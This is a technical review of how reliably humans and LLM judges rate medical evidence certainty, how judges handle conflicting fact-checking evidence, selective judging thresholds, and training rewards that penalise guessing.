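Training raters in a method helps, at least compared with having none. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses*, concluded that trained raters agree better when they use GRADE than when they judge evidence intuitively, and that two raters are enough for a reliable rating. In their study, having raters reach a consensus did not improve reliability further. Among Berkman and colleagues' raters, discussion roughly doubled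 agreement on imprecision but barely changed agreement on the overall grade, because two pairs can each settle their own differences and still reach different grades. Hiring more experienced raters may not help much either, since they tended to agree more than less experienced raters on the domains but less on the overall grade.

Other studies disagree about which domain is hardest. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier reliability studies and estimates that agreement on the overall grade is between fair and substantial. It lists imprecision among the most consistent domains and indirectness as the one that needs the most judgement. For *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments* (2014), Meader, King and colleagues had two reviewers apply a checklist to 29 meta-analyses.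 The reviewers agreed well on 70% of the items and had the most trouble with indirectness.

The difference probably comes from what the raters had to decide. Meader and colleagues' raters always had a pooled result, which makes imprecision easier to judge. Hartling and colleagues left out the hardest part of indirectness, whether the patients in the trials were similar enough to those in the question. They considered only whether the outcome was a substitute for the one that mattered and whether the trials compared the treatments directly. A developer can remove much of the disagreement about imprecision by giving raters a pooled interval and a minimal important difference (MID), but indirectness will still need judgement.

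### Whether the ratings predict anything

Agreement alone doesn't show that ratings measure certainty. Two raters who graded evidence by the first letter of the drug's name would have a kappa of 1. A better test is whether estimates with higher ratings change less as new studies appear. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) used the stability of estimates in place of the true effect, which researchers can rarely know.

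Gartlehner and colleagues started with 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had rated as high-certainty, each with more than eight trials. They prepared 160 summaries using only the earliest trials from each body of evidence. Thirteen professional reviewers graded the summaries, two to each, without knowing the final result. Gartlehner and colleagues considered an early estimate stable if it was similar in size to the final one and its statistical significance had not changed.

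Using the strictest of three definitions of "similar", Gartlehner and colleagues found that 71% of the estimates graded high were stable, but experts in an earlier survey had expected at least 86%. Among the estimates graded insufficient, 54% were stable, but the experts had expected at most a third. The reviewers agreed with one another moderately well (0.56 on a scale similar to kappa), so unreliable grading was probably not the only problem.

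The study also reports a C index, which is the chance that a randomly chosen stable estimate had a higher grade than a randomly chosen unstable one, with ties counting as half. The grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58, while random guessing would score 0.5. Ties pull the figure towards 0.5, and given how often the reviewers used each grade, roughly 30% of pairs would be ties. Among the other pairs, the stable estimate would have had the higher grade about 60% of the time, which is still poor.

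The test may be unfair to low ratings because all 50 bodies of evidence eventually reached high certainty, so it left out questions on which the evidence stayed weak. Gartlehner and colleagues conclude that many low and insufficient grades were too strict, but that may not be true of low-certainty evidence in general. The figure for high grades also rests on just 17 summaries. Of these, 12 were stable, while 15 stable summaries would have met the experts' expectations.

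Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues (2024), in *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, avoided this selection by following 150 Cochrane reviews of randomised trials, at all four levels, until their next update with new data. The share of results that kept both their direction and their statistical significance was:

| Original certainty | Reviews | Unchanged after the update |
|---|---|---|
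| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

The high certainty label was clearly informative, but the three lower levels were hard to tell apart. Very low certainty results may look stable because an imprecise, non-significant result will often stay non-significant after another small trial. It can then count as unchanged even though it never established anything.

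The pattern was more orderly when results were grouped by the number of limitations reviewers had found. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that 93% of results with no limitations were unchanged, compared with 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three. They also conclude that a lower rating can't show whether an estimate is too large, too small or correct. An earlier study, *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence*, similarly found no systematic difference in effect size between low- and high-certainty evidence. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a low rating means the true benefit is smaller than reported, unless it has identified a bias that would exaggerate the benefit.

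So an evaluator could perfectly reproduce reviewers' choices between moderate, low and very low certainty without being able to predict which findings will last. Those levels can still be worth learning because they determine what a report says and record real problems with the studies. But developers shouldn't treat them as probabilities that a finding is true.

### AI raters of risk of bias

Most tests of AI raters concern the risk of bias in single trials, which is one input to a GRADE rating. Reviewers often judge this risk with RoB 2, a Cochrane tool that covers five areas. In each area, raters answer "signalling questions", such as whether treatment was assigned at random, and the answers lead to an overall verdict of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

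Two studies reached very different results with this tool. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' ratings with published ratings of 100 trials. Kappa for the overall verdict ranged from 0.06 for OpenAI's o3 to 0.13 for Gemini Flash 2.0. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 97 trials, and GPT-5 reached 0.78.

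The choice of statistic explains only a little of this gap. Nyrhi and colleagues used unweighted kappa, while Liang and colleagues' 0.78 uses linear weights. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) includes o3's verdicts on 50 trials alongside those of the original reviewers, so both versions of kappa can be calculated from the same ratings. Kappa is 0.14 with linear weights and about 0.07 without, and the unweighted figure is almost the same as Nyrhi and colleagues' result for o3.

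GPT-5 probably accounts for more of the difference. Liang and colleagues' other two models, o3-mini and GPT-3.5, scored only 0.44 and 0.42 on the same trials with the same weighting. The prompts differed too. Liang and colleagues made the models answer every signalling question from a fixed list of options, whereas Nyrhi and colleagues uploaded the papers to ordinary chat windows with a standard prompt.

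The human ratings may explain much of the remaining gap between 0.13 and the 0.42 that even GPT-3.5 reached. Liang and colleagues took their ratings from a single Cochrane review, whose team presumably applied one standard throughout, while Nyrhi and colleagues took theirs from several meta-analyses by different teams. Gandhi and colleagues had their own panel rate the 50 trials without seeing the original reviewers' verdicts, and the two sets of human ratings agreed at only 0.36. A model that copied the panel exactly would therefore have scored 0.36 against the original reviewers. Nyrhi and colleagues cite typical kappas of just 0.15 to 0.20 for trained people using RoB 2, so a low score may reflect unreliable labels as well as a weak model.

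Despite the 0.78, GPT-5's agreement on bias in measuring outcomes was only 0.31. When Liang and colleagues checked its answers and explanations against passages from the trial reports, they found support for only about 64% of them. The checker was GPT-5 itself, and the search probably caused some of the failures, since support rose when the checker saw more passages. Still, a model can evidently reach the reviewers' verdict without giving reasons that a reader could confirm.

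AI raters don't all err in the same direction. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, o3 rated 34% of trials as high-risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the original reviewers. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, found the reverse when they gave GPT-4o only the methods sections and used an older version of the tool. GPT-4o rated 30 of the 75 trials as high-risk, while Cochrane reviewers had rated 53 that way. It agreed with the reviewers on 50.7% of trials, compared with 37.1% expected by chance (kappa of about 0.22).

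Two runs of GPT-4o agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.62. Variation between runs shows how inconsistent a model is. Developers sometimes run a model repeatedly to get a range of opinions, but that range can't replace the one among experts, who may all disagree with the model.

### AI raters of whole bodies of evidence

Šuster and colleagues trained a classifier, EvidenceGRADEr, to predict GRADE ratings for bodies of evidence rather than single trials. They extracted 13,440 rated bodies of evidence from 2,252 Cochrane reviews, along with the reviewers' reasons for rating down. They measured performance with F1, which is high only if most of the problems a classifier reports are real and it finds most of the real ones. F1 was 0.78 for risk of bias and 0.75 for imprecision, but only 0.3 to 0.4 for the other three domains, which have far fewer examples.

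Even the best of these scores is modest. Reviewers had downgraded about 60% of the evidence because of risk of bias, so a program that reported this problem every time would have an F1 of about 0.75. For the overall grade, F1 was 0.5 with four levels and 0.74 when Šuster and colleagues merged high with moderate and low with very low. The inputs included the reviewers' conclusions, which may reveal the rating, so a classifier run before reviewers write them could do worse.

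Šuster and colleagues dropped cases in which the listed reasons did not add up to the overall grade, which matters to anyone who reuses their data. Most of the mismatches seem to have come from their extraction software, but the filter would also remove cases in which reviewers had deliberately adjusted the total, as GRADE allows.

Other tools keep people more involved. *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence from Research Synthesis* describes SAQAT, which is meant partly to make raters more consistent. People answer checklist questions, and a model turns their answers into a grade. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) presents URSE, a proof-of-concept tool that is also semi-automated.

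The GRADE Working Group is building an official tool, GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tool applies written decision rules to each domain, under human oversight. GRADE experts have validated the rules, and a first version is online. The developers are still evaluating the rules and the interface, and will then seek the Working Group's formal approval. They plan to add generative AI later.

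Fixed rules settle how to combine the domains, so the same inputs always give the same grade, but raters can still disagree about the inputs. For example, *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) describes an AI tool for Core GRADE with which people must still choose the source of the baseline risk and the pooling method, so two teams could get different grades from the same software.

### What to store as a label

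Much apparent disagreement among raters arises because they were answering different questions. Developers should find the cause before deciding what to keep. In the four invented cases, for example, two competent raters might disagree like this:

| Case | Two ratings | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High; moderate | One rated "little or no effect", the other "some benefit" | Correct the second rater's target and ask for a new rating |
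| B | Low; very low | They disagree about whether so wide an interval justifies a third level down | Keep both ratings |
| C | Moderate; low | One rated "some benefit", the other "an important benefit" | Keep both, each with its target |
| D | Moderate; very low | One used fixed-effect pooling, the other random-effects | Specify random effects and ask for new ratings |

Only case B involves a real difference of judgement. Developers can prevent most of the other cases by giving every rater the same target, MID, pooled estimate and version of GRADE. They should then run a small pilot to find questions that still cause trouble.

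A language model can help with the pilot. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026) had five models apply a 21-item checklist to psychology studies that experts had already rated. They looked for items on which models and experts disagreed, then replaced vague terms, split double questions and removed "if so" follow-ups, and agreement improved. They also restricted items to what a paper could be expected to state, which could be a mistake for certainty ratings. Raters can easily agree on whether a paper reports how many patients dropped out, but they also need to judge whether the missing patients could have changed the result.

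When raters still disagree, storing every independent rating is better than storing a single consensus label. If three of five raters say "low" and two say "very low", a developer can train the model to assign 60% to low and 40% to very low. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the raters' shares. A majority label would teach the model that "very low" was as wrong as "high". The 60% is only a prediction of how raters would vote, so a report shouldn't present it as the certainty of the evidence. A report also shouldn't present a split among raters as conflicting evidence, because the trials themselves may agree.

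Raters should record their own grades before discussing them, because a label agreed on in discussion doesn't show how often experts differ. Discussion is still useful for catching misread tables, so developers can also store the agreed label, with the reason for any change.

Collecting several ratings per outcome takes a lot of expert time. Šuster and colleagues cite a median of 30 minutes for an experienced reviewer to assess one outcome, so five ratings each for 1,000 outcomes would take about 2,500 hours. Two ratings each would take 1,000 hours and show whether there is a dispute, but give little information about how widely other experts share each view. Collecting three more ratings for a subset of 200 outcomes would help measure this and add 300 hours. At least part of that subset should be chosen at random, because choosing only outcomes on which the first two raters disagreed would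 make disagreement look more common than it is.

Developers should collect a label for each domain as well as an overall grade. Domain labels show why evidence was marked down, and Djulbegovic and colleagues' results suggest that the number of problems predicts stability, while the three lower grades don't. Software can add up the levels deducted, and raters should record any adjustment to the total in a separate field, as the evaluator does. Since inconsistency, indirectness and publication bias are rare in Cochrane ratings, developers will need to find extra examples, or the model may learn to ignore them.

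Averaging raters' grades can produce one that nobody chose. If half the raters say "high" and half say "low", the average is "moderate", although the raters probably disagree about whether a particular flaw matters. One-level differences also vary in importance. Moving from high to moderate adds "probably" to GRADE's standard sentence, whereas moving from low to very low changes "may reduce admissions" to "the evidence is very uncertain". Linear and quadratic weights treat these two steps as equal, so developers who want to give partial credit for near misses should set a larger penalty for confusing low with very low.

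Merging levels would raise agreement, as it raised Šuster and colleagues' F1, but merging low with very low would erase a distinction an evaluator needs to report uncertain effects. If raters can't agree whether the evidence is low or very low, developers can keep both labels and ask more specifically whether the studies favour any conclusion about benefit or harm. In case B, raters who disagree about the grade could still agree that the studies don't favour any conclusion.

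## Changing labels, prompts, panels and thresholds without retraining

Developers can change how an LLM judge behaves without training it, by changing its labels, its prompt, the number of judges or the rule for accepting a verdict. These fixes take little effort, but they can make a judge perform worse, as the longer prompt did for several of the stronger models in MedEvidence. Xu tried most of them on one set of fact-checking claims and measured how often judges still picked a side when the evidence conflicted.

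### The claims and the judges

The claims come from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Its annotators labelled each claim supported, refuted, not enough evidence or conflicting. Xu used 285 claims: 150 conflicting, 35 with insufficient evidence, 50 supported and 50 refuted. Each judge received the evidence the annotators had collected and could not search for more. A judge that picked one side of a conflict had therefore seen evidence for both sides.

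A second set, VitaminC-Mixed, has 250 claims, 100 of them with conflicting evidence. Xu created each conflict by pairing a sentence that supports the claim with one that refutes it. The sentences come from Wikipedia pages before and after an edit, so the later one may be a correction that a judge would be right to follow. The figures below are for AVeriTeC unless stated otherwise.

Three judge models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) voted as a panel, and four others (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4) each judged alone.

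### Naming the label and explaining it

The last column shows how often judges answered "supported" or "refuted" on the 150 conflicting claims:

| Labels and instructions | Judge | Definite verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No "conflicting" label | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | 84.0% |
| No "conflicting" label | Panel of three | 88.7% |
| Label named, with a one-clause explanation | Four single judges | 59.3% to 64.4% |
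| Label with detailed instructions | Four single judges | 21.3% to 48.0% |
| Label with detailed instructions | Panel of three | 18.7% |

Without the label, a judge has no correct answer to give, so the first two rows mostly show that the label is necessary. Xu attributes the panel's improvement to the label, but the panel received the detailed instructions at the same time. With the label alone, the four single judges still gave a definite verdict on about 60% of conflicting claims.

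The detailed instructions list four situations that count as conflicting, such as evidence that supports one part of a claim and refutes another. They forbid the judge to turn such a case into "refuted", and they give three worked examples, all ending in "conflicting". Xu also tried a shorter version that kept a definition and the prohibition but dropped the list and the examples:

| Judge | Label named | With definition and prohibition | With list and examples too |
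|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.3% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.4% | about 34% | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.1% | 61.7% | 48.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.3% | 46.7% | 21.3% |

GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 got nearly all the benefit from the definition and the prohibition. The definition did almost nothing for gpt-oss-120b, which needed the list and examples, so developers should test the wording on the judge they plan to use.

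The detailed instructions also made judges report conflicts that weren't there. Compared with the bare label, they prevented 51 definite verdicts on conflicting claims for GPT-5.6 Terra but added 9 false reports of conflict on the 100 settled claims. For Mistral Small 4, they prevented 57 and added 15. Xu says in one passage that the detailed prompt produced fewer false conflicts, but the reported changes show that false conflicts fell when the detailed prompt was replaced with the bare label.

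That looks like a good trade only because more than half of the sample is conflicting. In AVeriTeC's development set, 38 of 500 claims are conflicting and 427 are settled. If the same error rates held for 1,000 claims in those proportions, the detailed instructions would prevent about 26 overcommitments by GPT-5.6 Terra and add about 77 false conflicts. For Claude Sonnet 5, they would prevent about 26 overcommitments and add about 26 false conflicts. Uncertain evidence is much more common in clinical reviews, so the instructions might be worth using there. Developers should repeat this calculation with their own mix of questions.

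### Judges that can find the conflict when asked

Xu then tested whether the judges had failed to detect the conflicts. Xu gave each judge the claim and evidence again in a fresh context, with no mention of verdicts or fact-checking, and asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. The judge had to quote a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had given a definite verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. They reported two sides on only 7.5% and 11.6%, respectively, of the settled claims they had judged correctly, so they weren't just answering yes.

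These two judges could find the conflict in about two thirds of the claims where their verdicts had left it out. The other two did too badly on the test to support a conclusion, since they recognised a conflict in only a little over half of the claims they had labelled conflicting. The test doesn't show that any judge had detected the conflict when it wrote its verdict, because the new question prompts it to look for one. The judges may have left conflicts out because training rewards a confident guess more than admitting uncertainty.

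An obvious fix is self-decomposition, in which the judge first lists the evidence on each side and then gives a verdict with the list in front of it. Xu kept the detailed instructions and compared the results:

| Judge | Definite verdicts on conflicting claims | False conflicts on settled claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% → 18.0% | 9% → 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2% → 22.1% | 5% → 8% |
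| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3% → 38.9% | 4% → 4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6% → 25.0% | 18% → 13% |

Only gpt-oss-120b clearly improved without a measurable downside. GPT-5.6 Terra avoided 17 overcommitments but added 11 false conflicts, so much of its gain came from choosing "conflicting" more often in general. The changes for Mistral Small 4 were too small to distinguish from chance.

The lists did not stop judges from picking a side. GPT-5.6 Terra still gave 27 definite verdicts on conflicting claims, 18 of them after it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 gave 33, 23 of them after listing such evidence. When trials report intervals, a program could compare them and restrict which verdicts the judge may return.

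### Combining votes and filtering verdicts

Xu also applied several acceptance rules to the panel's votes:

| Rule | Definite verdicts on 150 conflicting claims | Conflicts correctly reported | Correct verdicts on 100 settled claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 28 | 116 | 78 |
| "Conflicting" if any judge says so | 15 | 134 | 67 |
| Average confidence of at least 0.90 | 16 | 116 | 65 |
| Separate check for conflict | 15 | 129 | 65 |
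| Separate check and confidence of 0.90 | 9 | 129 | 56 |

Majority voting can discard a useful warning from a single judge. Xu had complete votes for 27 of the panel's 28 overcommitments. All three judges agreed on the direction in 14 of them, but in the other 13, two judges outvoted one that had declined to pick a side. Letting a single "conflicting" vote decide the verdict nearly halves the overcommitments without extra model calls, but it also loses 11 correct verdicts on settled claims.

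The confidence rule withholds a definite verdict when the judges' average stated confidence is below 0.90. It removes 12 overcommitments by abstaining, which leaves the 12 conflicts unreported and the claims for a person or another model to deal with. The rule also withholds 13 correct verdicts, because average confidence was nearly as high for overcommitments (0.902) as for correct verdicts (0.933). On the claim that face masks cause hypoxia (a shortage of oxygen), the evidence refuted the claim for healthy people but indicated a possible problem with prolonged N95 use in people with lung disease. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, so even a threshold of 0.95 would have let the verdict through.

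For the separate check, Claude Haiku 4.5 splits the claim into parts and marks whether the evidence on each is mixed. If the evidence on any part is mixed, the system changes a definite verdict to "conflicting". The check flagged 13 of the 28 overcommitments but also 21 of the 100 settled claims. It flagged the settled claim that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for a gruelling fitness regime because of a minor detail, although the evidence strongly supported the claim. When Xu used the check's verdicts in place of the panel's, only 39 of the 100 settled claims were judged correctly, so the check is useful only as a filter.

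Confidence and the separate check catch partly different errors, and using both ranks risky verdicts better than using confidence alone. This has not yet produced a clearly better rule, though. When Xu compared the combined filter with the confidence rule at the same number of definite verdicts, the combined filter did better at one setting and worse at another.

### Larger judges and more roles

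Developers can also use more computation on each claim. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compares judges of different sizes, a vote of five readings by one model, and a "Tribunal" with several roles on 300 AVeriTeC claims. Every procedure received the same evidence, mixed with passages written for other claims. In the Tribunal, two models propose quotations for or against the claim, and an auditor decides what each quotation shows without being told which side it was proposed to support. A program then works out the verdict, or abstains if the auditor accepts no quotations.

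| Procedure | Correct, of 300 | Correct on conflicting claims, of 45 | Definite verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge, 9 billion parameters | 186 | 7 | 75% |
| Qwen judge, 27 billion parameters | 156 | 1 | 81% |
| Vote of five by the 9B judge | 196 | 6 | 77% |
| Tribunal of 9B models | 164 | 0 | 78% |

None of these procedures handled conflicting evidence well. The Tribunal reports a conflict only if the auditor accepts quotations on both sides, which happened in two of 958 verdicts across all versions. Voting helped a little on other claims but not on claims with conflicting evidence, presumably because repeated readings by one model share the same biases.

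The larger judge lost points mainly through false uncertainty, answering "not enough information" on 59 of the 105 supported claims. One claim named two men who had received prison sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but didn't name the men, so the larger judge answered "not enough information", while the smaller judge accepted the claim. This doesn't show that larger models make worse judges in general, because all the models were fairly small, ran in compressed form with their reasoning switched off, and used a prompt developed on the 9B model.

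The prompt probably also explains part of the poor result on conflicting claims. Pavlíček and colleagues told judges that one refuted part is enough to refute a compound claim, whereas Xu's detailed instructions define the same mixture as conflicting. Both studies scored the answers against AVeriTeC's labels. If a developer's prompt and answer key define a label differently, answers that follow the prompt will be counted as errors.

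A panel also benefits from judges that make different mistakes. Pavlíček and colleagues measured how much two judges' errors overlap, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected from their accuracy alone and 1 is complete overlap. The 27B Qwen judge scored 0.78 with a similar-sized judge from Google's Gemma family, but only 0.52 with the 9B Qwen judge. Choosing models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent votes, so developers should compare candidates' errors on labelled cases.

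### What further searching can repair

The judges in Xu's study overcommitted when evidence was missing as well as when it conflicted. The four single judges gave definite verdicts on 8.6% to 28.6% of the 35 claims with insufficient evidence. On VitaminC-Mixed, three of the four overcommitted more often when evidence was insufficient than when it conflicted.

Pavlíček and colleagues produced the same error by removing the relevant evidence and leaving only passages about other claims. The 9B judge still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the Tribunal on 38. In one case, the Tribunal quoted a passage about a prank website called React 365 to refute the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals.

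Searching can help when evidence exists but the judge doesn't have it. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had judges mark answers to general-knowledge questions, first from memory and then with web search results. The accuracy of one small judge, Qwen3-8B, rose from 54% to 79% on one set of questions and from 44% to 88% on another.

A search can't correct a one-sided report of the conflicting trials in case D, because the judge already has both trials. It might still find an explanation for the conflict, such as a difference between the two trials' patients, which would change the correct report.

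Even when evidence is missing, searching helps only if somebody has done the research. If reviewers have looked thoroughly and found no usable study, "insufficient data" is the correct final report. An evaluator that keeps searching until it can give a verdict may rely on a source like the prank website. Search results can also make a judge less certain. This happened on 14% to 29% of questions in Badshah and colleagues' tests, mostly where the results were only partly relevant or disagreed.

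### How far to trust the "conflicting" labels

The biggest weakness of Xu's study is that nobody independently confirmed the labels. AVeriTeC's annotators agreed reasonably well overall (kappa of 0.619), but there is no separate figure for the "conflicting" label. Xu planned an independent check but completed only a trial round, in which two reviewers labelled the same 20 claims. One reviewer kept three claims as conflicting and the other kept two, with no overlap. After discussing those five, they kept one. In a separate reading, nine of the 20 claims were too vague to be true or false, for example because they gave no date or used an undefined word such as "unfair".

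Some apparent overcommitments may therefore be reasonable answers to mislabelled claims. For example, "refuted" is arguably a fair verdict on the claim that masks cause hypoxia. Comparing prompts on the same claims is more reliable than using the absolute rates, but wrong "conflicting" labels would still inflate the score of any prompt that pushes judges towards that answer.

AVeriTeC's category is also broader than conflicting evidence as meant here, such as two trials with opposite results, because it includes claims that are literally true but leave out important context. No one has run the same series of fixes on clinical evidence.

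The exact rates may vary even for one model. When Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompt, it gave the same verdict on only 78% of claims. It gave definite verdicts on 48.3% of conflicting claims on one service and 38.8% on the other.

### Selective judging

The confidence rule above used a threshold of 0.90, and nothing guaranteed how many errors would remain. In selective judging, a developer first chooses an acceptable error rate and then uses human-labelled cases to find a threshold that keeps to it. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, do this for judges that compare two answers. Their method aims to ensure that

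P(judge agrees with the human label | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

where λ is the threshold and α is the highest acceptable error rate. The threshold depends on which cases people happened to label, so an unlucky sample can produce a bad one. The developer therefore also sets δ, the largest acceptable chance of that happening.

To find the threshold, the developer runs the judge on the labelled cases and starts with a threshold high enough to keep only its most confident verdicts. A standard binomial calculation gives an upper limit on the true error rate of those verdicts. Suppose 200 verdicts meet the threshold and 12 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 6%, and the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 9.6%, which meets a 10% target. With 14 errors, the upper limit would be about 10.7%, which would miss it. The developer keeps lowering the threshold until the upper limit exceeds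 the target, then uses the last threshold that met it.

Jung and colleagues found that judges' own confidence was usually too high. They measured confidence better by showing the judge examples of different annotators' choices and averaging its answers. If a cheap model wasn't confident enough, they passed the case to a stronger one. On comparisons of chatbot answers with a target of 85% agreement with people, the method met its target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. It gave verdicts on 63% of cases and withheld them on the rest. GPT-4-turbo agreed with people 77.8% of the time when it had to judge every case. People agreed less with one another on the withheld cases (81.5%) than on the accepted ones (90.2%), so the judge was withholding verdicts on cases that were harder for people too.

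A weaker guarantee lets the judge give more verdicts. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) controls the error rate on average over possible sets of labelled cases. At a 10% target, this would allow up to 19 errors among 200 accepted verdicts. *SCOPE* also shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averages its probabilities, which lowers the judge's confidence if it prefers whichever answer comes first.

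*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* applies selective judging to factual answers. If the judge isn't confident enough from memory, it searches the web and tries again with a second threshold. At a 20% error limit, web search raised the share of questions on which Qwen3-8B gave a verdict from 7% to 82% on one set. The 82% result doesn't have the full guarantee, because the proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, and Badshah and colleagues chose theirs after trying many pairs. A strict correction for trying many pairs cut the 82% to 5%. They consider the correction far too conservative, and the observed error rates stayed within the limits without it.

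All three methods assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues still met their targets more than 90% of the time on answers from models that were not in the labelled set. But a policy model changes throughout training, partly in response to the judge's scores. A threshold set at the start may stop being valid, and developers would then need to label new answers and recalibrate.

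### Why a confidently wrong judge can pass

Even when its assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the overall error rate. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 claims, 50 of them conflicting. It gives a confident, definite verdict on every claim and is wrong on 4% of the 950 settled ones. It therefore makes 38 errors on settled claims and 50 on conflicting ones, for an overall error rate of 8.8%, which meets a 10% limit even though the judge got every conflicting claim wrong.

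The error can also go uncounted. *SCOPE* leaves out ties and allows only "A is better" or "B is better". *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* allows only "true" or "false", and prompts the judge to use its "best judgment" when the search results are inconclusive. If no labelled case has "conflicting" as its correct answer, calibration can't show how often the judge should have answered "conflicting".

Two-way probabilities also don't distinguish balanced evidence from a judge's low confidence. *SCOPE* treats an even split between two answers as the highest possible uncertainty, even if the judge has high confidence that the evidence is balanced. Distinguishing the two requires separate labels for "conflicting" and "uncertain effect", and a confidence score that gives the probability that the chosen label is correct.

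The developer can then set a separate limit on the overcommitment rate. A basic check needs only 29 randomly chosen conflicting cases. If a judge with a fixed threshold gives no definite verdict on any of them, its overcommitment rate on such cases is below 10% with 95% confidence. False uncertainty also needs a limit, since a judge that always answered "conflicting" would pass this check. Finding 29 cases that experts agree are conflicting will be hard, given that Xu's two reviewers agreed on only one of 20 claims, and only after discussion.

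## Choosing a training reward that pays for warranted uncertainty

Training can change an evaluator's habits, which prompts and thresholds only work around. The evaluator can itself be trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how well its reports match experts' labels. The simplest reward, one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, encourages guessing.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

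*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, some guess always has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Suppose a question has a finite number of possible answers, at least one of them correct. The probabilities that each answer is correct must add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above 0. Its expected score equals that probability. This holds however little the model knows. Someone with no idea of a stranger's birthday still scores 1/365 on average by naming a date.

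Letting the model search for evidence doesn't change this, because guessing is still rewarded whenever the search fails. Kalai and colleagues also looked at ten widely used benchmarks. Nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

### Charging for wrong answers

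A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess. The developer chooses a threshold τ between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and an abstention earns 0. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

so it pays only when p is above τ. At τ = 0.75, a correct answer earns 0.25 and a wrong one loses 0.75. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.05 on average by answering, while one with a 60% chance loses 0.15.

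Kalai and colleagues scale the same rule differently, giving 1 point for a correct answer and deducting τ/(1 − τ) points for a wrong one. At τ = 0.75 the deduction should be 3 points, but they list it as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. They recommend stating the threshold in the question so that a single model can adjust its caution to each use.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with a simpler three-way reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering then earns 2p − 1 on average, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. They tested it on factual questions, not on mixed evidence. With search results to read, Llama 3.1 8B did as follows on one benchmark:

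| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| +1 if correct, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-way reward halved the errors but also slightly reduced the number of correct answers. Giving "I don't know" a reward of 0.5 raises the threshold for answering to 0.75, and it increased abstentions to 33.7%. A penalty of 0.5 reduced them to 15.4%.

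Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this kind of training harder to control. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, they tried the same three rewards on three models and three sets of factual questions, without search results. In eight of the nine combinations, the share of questions answered moved by less than five percentage points, and sometimes in the wrong direction. The training also seems to have taught the models more about answering than about abstaining. Of the questions the trained models declined, the original models had answered about 84% incorrectly. A filter that withheld the same number of the original models' answers did equally well. Training for accuracy alone and then adding a filter gave an average error rate about 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's.

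In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the exact threshold rule and found no consistent gain from tying the reward to the requested threshold, τ. One difficulty is that the training method samples several responses to a question and compares each one's score with the average of the others. If every response is an answer rather than an abstention, raising τ lowers all the scores equally, so the comparisons don't change and the model learns nothing about the threshold.

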